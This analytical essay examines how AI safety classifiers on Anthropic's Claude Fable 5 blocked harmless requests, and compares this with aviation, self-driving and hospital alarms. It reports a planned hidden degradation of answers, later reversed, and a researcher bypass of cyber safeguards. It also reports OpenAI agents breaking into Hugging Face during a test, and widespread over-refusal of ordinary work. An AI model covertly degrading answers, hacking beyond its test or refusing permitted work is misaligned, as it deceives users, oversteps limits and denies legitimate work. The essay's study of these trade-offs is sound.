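Catching more harmful requests barely changes this. Even if a filter caught all of them, still only about 0.2% of its blocks would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.05%, nearly 2% of blocks would be correct, and for half of them to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A filter with this record is not necessarily overcautious. It blocks about 526 harmless requests for each harmful one, which is worthwhile if the harm is more than 526 times as bad as a false block. At the waterworks, cutting off the hospital would be 5,000 times as bad as missing a flush, so the manager should accept that ratio if she cannot get a better one. But from day to day, she sees several hundred harmless jobs blocked in a row.

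## What AI companies did when their safety filters blocked too much

AI companies have had to make the waterworks manager's decision in public. Their filters are trained classifiers and don't weigh theories, but the companies' record still shows what operators change when users complain, and what else leads them to make changes.

A company whose classifier blocks too much can raise the score needed to block a request, which lets through more harmless requests and more harmful ones. It can retrain the classifier to tell the two apart better, without necessarily letting through more harmful requests. It can allow a subject it used to forbid. Or it can exempt users whose identity it has checked. All four reduce the number of blocks, so readers can't tell from a drop in blocks alone how safety changed.

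Chat models of 2023 and early 2024 often refused harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Those refusals came from the models' own training. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones did this much less often. By June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models reported very low rates of refusing harmless prompts on ordinary policy topics. The complaints that month were about separate classifiers placed around the model.

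### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations because of its skill at hacking. In the public version, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, unless they had set up a fallback.

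Anthropic expected many false blocks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get past. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, it blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. By blocking too much in a few fields, Anthropic was able to release the model sooner for everyone else.

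Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts whole sessions and includes requests that deserved to be blocked, so it is not a false-positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it for one. If a session has 20 exchanges and each has an independent 0.26% chance of setting off a classifier, about 5% of sessions will be affected.

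The average also depends on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Security specialists fared worse. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US found that the term "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, often triggered a fallback.

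Some blocks had little to do with danger. Understanding AI's question "What is protein?" was blocked, but went through when it asked again a day later. Exploring ChatGPT's *Anthropic Released Fable 5* describes a fallback triggered by a request to summarise Anthropic's own launch announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

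These anecdotes cannot show how often requests were blocked, because people write about surprising blocks and not about uneventful sessions. But the security complaints fit Anthropic's description of a classifier that detected requests "related to cybersecurity", whether or not the person asking meant harm.

Anthropic had tested more thoroughly for harmful requests that the filter missed than for harmless ones that it blocked. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The public could therefore learn a good deal about how well the filter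 resisted attack, but could learn only that false blocks occurred in fewer than one session in 20.

### A hidden restriction becomes visible

The loudest complaint was about a different safeguard. According to the original system card, Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers to requests that appeared aimed at developing frontier language models, and users would not be able to tell. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics said in Understanding AI and elsewhere that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already catching its work on running AI models efficiently.

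A false block does more harm when the company hides it. A researcher who knows she has been moved to a weaker model can rephrase her question or use another company's model. If she doesn't know, she may base further work on a bad answer. She also can't report the mistake, so the developer loses one of its main ways of finding out that the filter is wrong.

Anthropic reversed course late on 10 June, a day after the launch. It apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. From then on, it openly sent flagged requests to an Opus model, as it did with requests about biology or cybersecurity.

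Anthropic kept the restriction. The revised system card still aims to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards, and the classifier still covers work such as designing AI chips and the infrastructure for training large models. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* adds that the visible version would produce more false positives. This may be because visible blocks let people test which wordings get through, so the classifier has to block more broadly. If so, making the safeguard visible, which was Anthropic's fastest concession to its users, increased the number of harmless requests it blocked.

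### A suspension that led to a stricter filter

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Officials were worried that the filter had let too much through, not that it had blocked too much. By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. In response to their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

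Anthropic then tested whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the researchers had only got into the safety margin.

Anthropic tightened the filter anyway. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On this evidence, the new classifier interrupted programmers more often for a small safety gain, since attackers could already have got everything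 the technique exposed from weaker models.

Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports that a benchmarking project called BridgeMind reran its coding tests the day after Fable 5 returned and saw the debugging score drop from 86.2 to 25.9. The filter sent nine of the 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero, even though Opus 4.8 might have fixed the bugs. The score therefore measures how often the filter intercepted tasks, not how well a user's bug would have been fixed. Because the test had only 12 tasks, the true share of similar tasks that the filter intercepted could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

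A wide margin can also create pressure to widen it further. Any request in the margin that gets past the filter counts as a bypass, even if it is harmless. A wider margin leaves more of these bypasses to find, and an official who hears of one may not be able to tell it from a serious failure. Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would score how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon report should have scored low on how much it helped an attacker.

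### How Anthropic reduced the blocking

Between July and September, Anthropic announced three changes that led to fewer blocks.

| Release | What changed | Reported effect on blocks | Reported safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | Looser cybersecurity filter on a less dangerous model | About 85% fewer cyber interventions expected than on Fable 5 | Far behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits |
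| Fable 5 biology update, 7 August | Rewritten rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | More precise cyber classifier, and permission to look for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code | No critical-severity jailbreak found |

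Anthropic set the strictness of Opus 5's filters according to what the model could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the model comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains well behind at turning them into attacks. Its classifiers therefore let users search source code for flaws but block exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points). A developer frustrated by Fable 5 could switch to a nearly comparable Anthropic model at half the price. Opus 5 also took over the biology requests that Fable 5 wouldn't answer, so each false block disrupted users' work less even before the number of false blocks fell.

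The biology update is the clearest case of a better classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which requests the classifier should catch, described the harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could then interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and explain school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional researchers and drug developers could not use the stronger model for them.

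The process took about two months from launch. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't include the share of these requests that the old and new versions missed. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update reduced safety.

Even the 85% is hard to interpret, because Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August, Anthropic described it as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a fall in how often the filter fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the first description, but not the second, part of the fall could in principle come from harmful requests that now get through.

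Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model may now look for software vulnerabilities. But in June, the company had listed vulnerability-finding among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers were meant to block, so blocking those requests was correct under its rules at the time. That part of the reduction came from a rule change in September, which did not require a more accurate classifier.

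Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, 40 of them on requests to find vulnerabilities. Allowing those requests would remove 40 interventions, and a more accurate classifier would have to remove another 20 to reach a 60% fall. If 60 of the 100 had been on such requests, the new rule alone would have produced the entire fall. Anthropic hasn't said which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's 60% figure compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter version from July. If July's tightening had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut would leave them only 40% below the launch level.

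The safety case for the new rule rested on a judgement that helping defenders find flaws is worth more than the help it gives attackers. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations, in addition to automated tests by the security company Gray Swan, and found no critical-severity jailbreak. This is evidence that the remaining safeguards hold, but it doesn't show whether the rule was right, because people no longer need a jailbreak to find vulnerabilities with the model. Finding vulnerabilities was also the main activity described in the Amazon report that led to the suspension less than three months earlier.

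None of these announcements describes simply raising the score at which a classifier fires. Anthropic doesn't publish these cut-offs, so any of the three changes could still include a higher one.

### Exemptions for verified users

A better classifier cannot separate a harmless request from a harmful one when both have the same wording. A company testing its own network's security may send exactly the same request as an intruder. The filter must then allow both or block both, unless it has information about the person asking.

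Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives accepted organisations reduced safeguards for work on systems they are authorised to protect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The security blog jcmunera reports that the programme began with Claude Opus 4.7, before Fable 5 existed. It at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models, but by the autumn an Anthropic support page listed tiers that included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Unverified users can still review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known problems, but the filters may interrupt them when they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works.

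A similar scheme for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 for research and development while the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September, in partnership with the US government, though only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at the time.

Exempting vetted users can remove many false blocks while keeping the filter as strict for everyone else. If professional security workers make up 1% of users but get half of the false blocks, exempting them halves the total. Raising the cut-off enough to achieve the same result would loosen the filter for all users. The risk shifts to the vetting, since an attacker who passes the check or steals a verified account also gets the looser filter.

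Verification also burdens honest users. In November, an engineer who writes as techtipsy asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy complains that applying for an exemption means waiting several business days, handing over a passport or identity card and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no certainty of approval. Retaining data lets Anthropic look for misuse afterwards, so for verified users the programme replaces some blocking with inspection. That may suit a security company that constantly needs to do such work, but it isn't worthwhile for an engineer with one bug to fix.

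### Incidents push the other way

OpenAI was under pressure to tighten its safeguards too. In July 2026, some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused some of its work on models after the incident. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, refused advanced cybersecurity requests. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI says it plans to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This is much the same arrangement as Anthropic's, with a strict filter for the public and a looser one for selected users.

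A filter on customers' requests wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were OpenAI's own and were running in a test. But the attack showed vividly what such models can do, and a company would find it hard to loosen its cyber filters soon afterwards.

Anthropic's timetable suggests that government pressure can be much stronger than pressure from users. After the government stepped in, Anthropic had a stricter cyber classifier ready within 18 days. Users who complained about biology blocks waited about two months, and those who wanted to look for vulnerabilities with Fable waited nearly three. Part of the difference is technical, because blocking one known technique is easier than learning to recognise thousands of harmless requests. But the government could also take the product off the market, while a dissatisfied user could only switch to a competitor. The exception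 was hidden degradation, which Anthropic reversed quickly, but that only required changing what happened after the classifier fired.

### Did users leave?

Some users looked elsewhere, but nobody seems to have published a count. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His account is better evidence than a single complaint because he sees which models customers choose, but his business benefits when they use several, and Axios gives no numbers.

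techtipsy did switch, at least for one job. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run without the developer's filters. He reports that it confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked that the fix worked.

In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), the writer describes being tempted to switch to Google's Gemini after Claude refused to help with a short story about aliens and religion. The same prompts worked in a new conversation. The writer guesses that Anthropic had tightened its models to reassure the government, but offers no evidence. The writer had already considered switching because Gemini was better value, and had not switched by the time of writing. The refusal also seems to have come from the model itself, so a better classifier might not have prevented it.

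Competition had a clearer effect on price. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by usage, because it was short of computing capacity. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the software developer Willison (2026) attributed the decision mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer filter interventions, lower costs and new privacy options, and Axios presented all three as ways to retain customers. Even if users stayed because of that release, the reason might have been the lower costs or privacy options rather than the change in filters.

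The break-even argument depends on the share of activity that moves to unguarded systems, which can't be determined from these cases. Who moves also matters. techtipsy argues that criminals already use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If he is right, the people an overcautious filter drives away are mostly harmless. Anthropic would lose their business, but the number of cyberattacks would hardly change, and the argument's assumption that harmful actions are as common among those who leave as among those who stay would be too pessimistic.

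This reassurance applies to misuse, not to accidents. Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to stop people who intend harm, whereas a guardrail like the one at the waterworks also protects well-meaning people from their agent's mistakes. A manager who replaces it with an unguarded agent doesn't want to cut off the hospital's water, but the worn valve could still fail and do so.

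## What operators of vehicles, aircraft and hospitals did about frequent false alarms

When an AI company loosens a filter, outsiders may learn how many fewer requests it blocks, but they rarely learn whether any harm followed. Records are better in transport and medicine, where crash investigators find out whether someone had turned off a warning and hospital software logs the alerts that doctors dismiss.

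### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that Uber had restricted automatic braking in two ways, only one of them because of false alarms.

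Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to rank competing commands from two systems.

Uber added a delay to its own software because it was worried about false alarms. If a collision was avoidable only by braking harder than about 0.7 g, or very abruptly, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but she received no alert. After the delay, the car braked hard only if the permitted braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce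 the severity of an impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | By turns unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | One-second delay begins |
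| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The software had wasted most of the time available to react before the delay began. It didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified the woman it discarded its record of her movements. By 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision already required harder braking than Uber permitted. Without the delay, the alert would have sounded a second earlier, but the car still wouldn't have braked hard. If Uber had also allowed braking to soften an impact, the car would probably have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, according to a rough calculation from the logged speeds and Uber's braking limits.

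Volvo's own system might have done much more. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when an outside laboratory staged the crash with a dummy, the system also avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. The restriction that probably reduced protection the most was therefore unrelated to false alarms.

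The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and the Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not list false alarms, but it found separately that the limits on emergency braking and the loss of Volvo's system had increased the risk. Uber relied on a person to make up for both, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two people per car to one.

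### Medication alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations, but doctors can often override the warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research linking such software to reductions of up to 81% in inpatient medication errors, and other research in which doctors overrode more than 90% of alerts. These findings are compatible because, if only eight alerts in 100 are useful, a doctor can dismiss the other 92 without losing any protection.

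Doctors who override an alert don't always ignore it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts from a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. In about 60% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended, though this doesn't prove that they did.

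*The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that doctors accepted 71% to 78% of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit, but cites override rates of 49% to 96% elsewhere.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows more about how doctors choose which alerts to override. The alerts cover common painkillers and are based on how quickly a patient's genes allow the body to break them down. Doctors overrode 37% of them between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not. The override rate was also lower for patients with the poorest metabolism of the drugs (30%) than for those with intermediate metabolism (39%). Doctors were apparently using what they knew about the patient, although having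 taken a drug before doesn't make it safe.

None of these rates measures harm. A doctor who correctly dismisses useless alerts and a doctor who has stopped reading them can have the same override rate. To tell the two doctors apart, somebody has to judge each override and find out what happened to the patient.

### How unreliable an aid can be before it does harm

Laboratory researchers know which alarms are real and can compare people with and without an aid. The psychologists Wickens and Dixon reviewed such experiments in 2007 to find the reliability below which an aid is worse than none. They included only studies in which people could also see the raw information and knew that the aid made mistakes. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), which draws on their review, puts the threshold at around 75% correct. It adds that people may keep depending on an aid below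 that threshold even when they would do better to ignore it.

In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues later tested the threshold by combining the results of 12 studies, and put it at 65%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, too wide for the estimate to serve as a design standard. They also found no reliable link between people's performance and either the false-alarm rate or the share of alarms that were valid. The studies were too few and too varied for this to show that false alarms are harmless.

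Overall reliability can also be misleading when danger is rare. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft that may come too close to each other. The software exceeded the 65% threshold only when they counted the safe pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored. An AI filter can likewise be right about nearly every request even though most of its blocks are mistakes.

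People can also underuse a good aid. McCarley (2020) gave participants an aid that stated how certain it was and would be right about 93% of the time if the two possible answers were equally common and it favoured neither. Participants still combined its advice with their own judgement so poorly that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies he modelled. A more accurate alarm may therefore not be enough if people have to decide how to respond to it.

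### Ground-proximity warnings

Controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground, was once the leading cause of death in commercial aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made ground-proximity warnings compulsory for US airlines in 1974. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first systems relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and gave little warning of steeply rising terrain ahead.

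These cockpit warning systems also gave many false warnings. In 1981, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* reported Boeing's finding that unwanted warnings had at one stage occurred on one in every ten approaches. Crews got into the habit of checking their instruments before reacting. People normally respond to a critical warning within one to four seconds, but pilots took five to 15 seconds or more. That delay could use up all the time available. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the warning in a typical crash sounded for less than ten seconds before impact.

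Two crashes particularly worried the Board. Near Pensacola in 1978, a pilot kept descending while the warning sounded for nine seconds, until the flight engineer switched it off because he mistakenly thought he had been told to. The Board believed that a prompt response would have prevented the crash. On Tenerife in 1980, the crew had five seconds to respond. The pilot increased thrust and reversed his turn but didn't climb, although climbing would have cleared the ridge. Distrust of the warning could plausibly explain the first crash, but the second looks more like a failure of training.

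The early warnings still saved lives. *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) concluded that the airborne system and a similar one on the ground had dramatically reduced accidents, and found no evidence that false alarms had caused any. The FAA's proposal in the Federal Register (1990) cites a study of incident reports from 1976 to 1980 in which these systems were apparently the only warning in six near-disasters. These findings are compatible with the Board's concern about delays. Overcaution wasted some of the protection, since a pilot who ignored a genuine warning lost its benefit, but that pilot would probably have crashed without the system too.

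In the 1990s, Honeywell added a database of terrain and obstacles so that the system could compare the aircraft's position with the landscape ahead. The FAA (2000) required this kind of system on many aircraft because it warned crews much earlier and kept working when the aircraft was set up for landing.

The accident record improved greatly after the enhanced system came into service. In 1995, before its introduction, an American Airlines jet had hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. Potter (2006), in *SE001*, reports that by May 2006 no US-registered aeroplane with the enhanced system had had an accident of this kind. AIN (2008) reported a rate of zero among equipped aircraft, which by then numbered more than 16,000 worldwide. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* reports that the accident rate has fallen by a factor of seven since 1998 and that almost 99% of flights use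 some form of terrain warning. Other safety improvements may have contributed to that fall, so the record of the equipped aircraft is stronger evidence.

False alarms also became much rarer. FlightGlobal reports that Honeywell's 2005 data suggested up to 60 warnings, false or genuine, per million departures. That is roughly 1,700 times fewer than one in ten, though the two figures don't count exactly the same thing. The UK regulator estimated 26 alerts per million flights, about 23 of them false, and still worried that false alarms might slow pilots' reactions. But Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that in data from more than 18 million flights, pilots who responded to an alert most often did so after two seconds. The recordings stopped ten seconds after each alert, so they would have missed any later responses.

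### Three outcomes of loosening

Loosening an alarm system reduces protection when it silences real alarms along with false ones. In 2016, a small airliner operated by Hageland Aviation hit a mountain ridge near Togiak, Alaska. Head (2023), in *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts*, explains that the plane's terrain system gave warnings within 700 feet of the ground, although Hageland's pilots could legally fly as low as 500. The pilots routinely switched the warnings off because so many were unwanted, and the NTSB concluded that this had probably happened on the fatal flight. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of false alarms leading people to disable a warning that might have prevented deaths.

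An operator who removes only the useless alarms loses no protection. Darby reports that almost half of certain terrain alerts occurred because the destination runway was missing from the aircraft's database. Adding the runway stops the false warning on that approach and leaves the warnings about mountains in place. Hospitals can make similar repairs. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was intended for hospital admissions but went off when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Correcting that trigger would not remove any warning the hospital wanted.

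After the Togiak crash, regulators reduced the warning height from 700 feet to 500. This removed alerts about legal flight, but it also shortened the warning for a pilot descending by mistake, by 12 seconds at 1,000 feet per minute. The change still makes flights safer if enough pilots leave the system on because of it.

Redesign can both reduce false alarms and add protection. One free upgrade to Honeywell's software cut false alarms caused by faulty satellite positions and extended coverage to within a quarter of a mile of the runway, where it had previously stopped one nautical mile away. FlightGlobal reports that a Mexican airliner without the upgrade clipped power lines 0.6 miles from the runway, and its crew got no alert.

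Uber also redesigned its system after the Tempe crash. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

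These outcomes match the difference between inflation that only scales up risk estimates and inflation that changes their order. An operator can safely remove false alarms if something distinguishes them from real ones. The terrain database supplied the information needed to tell them apart, whereas the off switch in Alaska silenced all terrain warnings, real or false.

### What carries over to an automatic guardrail

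Most of these systems warn a person, who then decides what to do. Slow responses and habitual dismissals can't weaken a guardrail that automatically blocks actions. The laboratory thresholds of 65% and 75% don't apply to it either, because they describe people combining an aid's advice with their own judgement.

Both problems return if the guardrail sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer, or if an operator loosens it and expects a person to catch what gets through, as Uber did. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare.

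The pressure to loosen an automatic guardrail may be stronger than the pressure pilots or doctors felt, because a false block stops the work, while a pilot can keep flying through a false warning and a doctor can dismiss one with a click. The adjustment is also often less precise. A doctor overrides one alert for one patient, perhaps knowing that the patient has tolerated the drug for years, but raising a guardrail's harm threshold affects every action.

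Strict rules against overriding alarms are easier to defend once false alarms are rare. In 1981, the NTSB recommended that airlines require pilots to climb immediately after a terrain warning unless they could see at once that the ground was clear. It argued that such procedures were needed especially because better designs had "virtually eliminated nuisance warnings". A regulator who wants to stop operators from switching off AI guardrails may likewise have to reduce false blocks first.

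Intervening can also cause harm. Head describes an air-ambulance pilot who climbed into cloud in 2013, lost control and crashed. The NTSB concluded that he had probably climbed in response to an obstacle alert. Uber feared that false alarms would make its cars perform extreme manoeuvres on public roads. A guardrail that interrupts an agent halfway through a repair can likewise create a danger that would not have existed if the agent had finished the repair or never started it.

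Accident records cannot show how likely operators are to loosen a guardrail, or how likely harm is to follow, because investigators usually have no reason to examine flights on which a pilot silenced the warnings and landed safely. The Togiak crash shows only that loosening a guardrail can remove protection when it is needed.

Designers of an automatic guardrail also have a harder time learning from its mistakes. After a false terrain warning, the aircraft flies on, which shows that the warning was unnecessary. Honeywell's system records the 20 seconds before each alert and the ten seconds after it. When a guardrail blocks an action, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Developers can get some of this information by running a new guardrail in the background, as Anthropic did with a classifier in December 2025, while an existing safeguard still decides what to block. They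 can then see the results of actions that the new guardrail would have stopped but the old one allowed.
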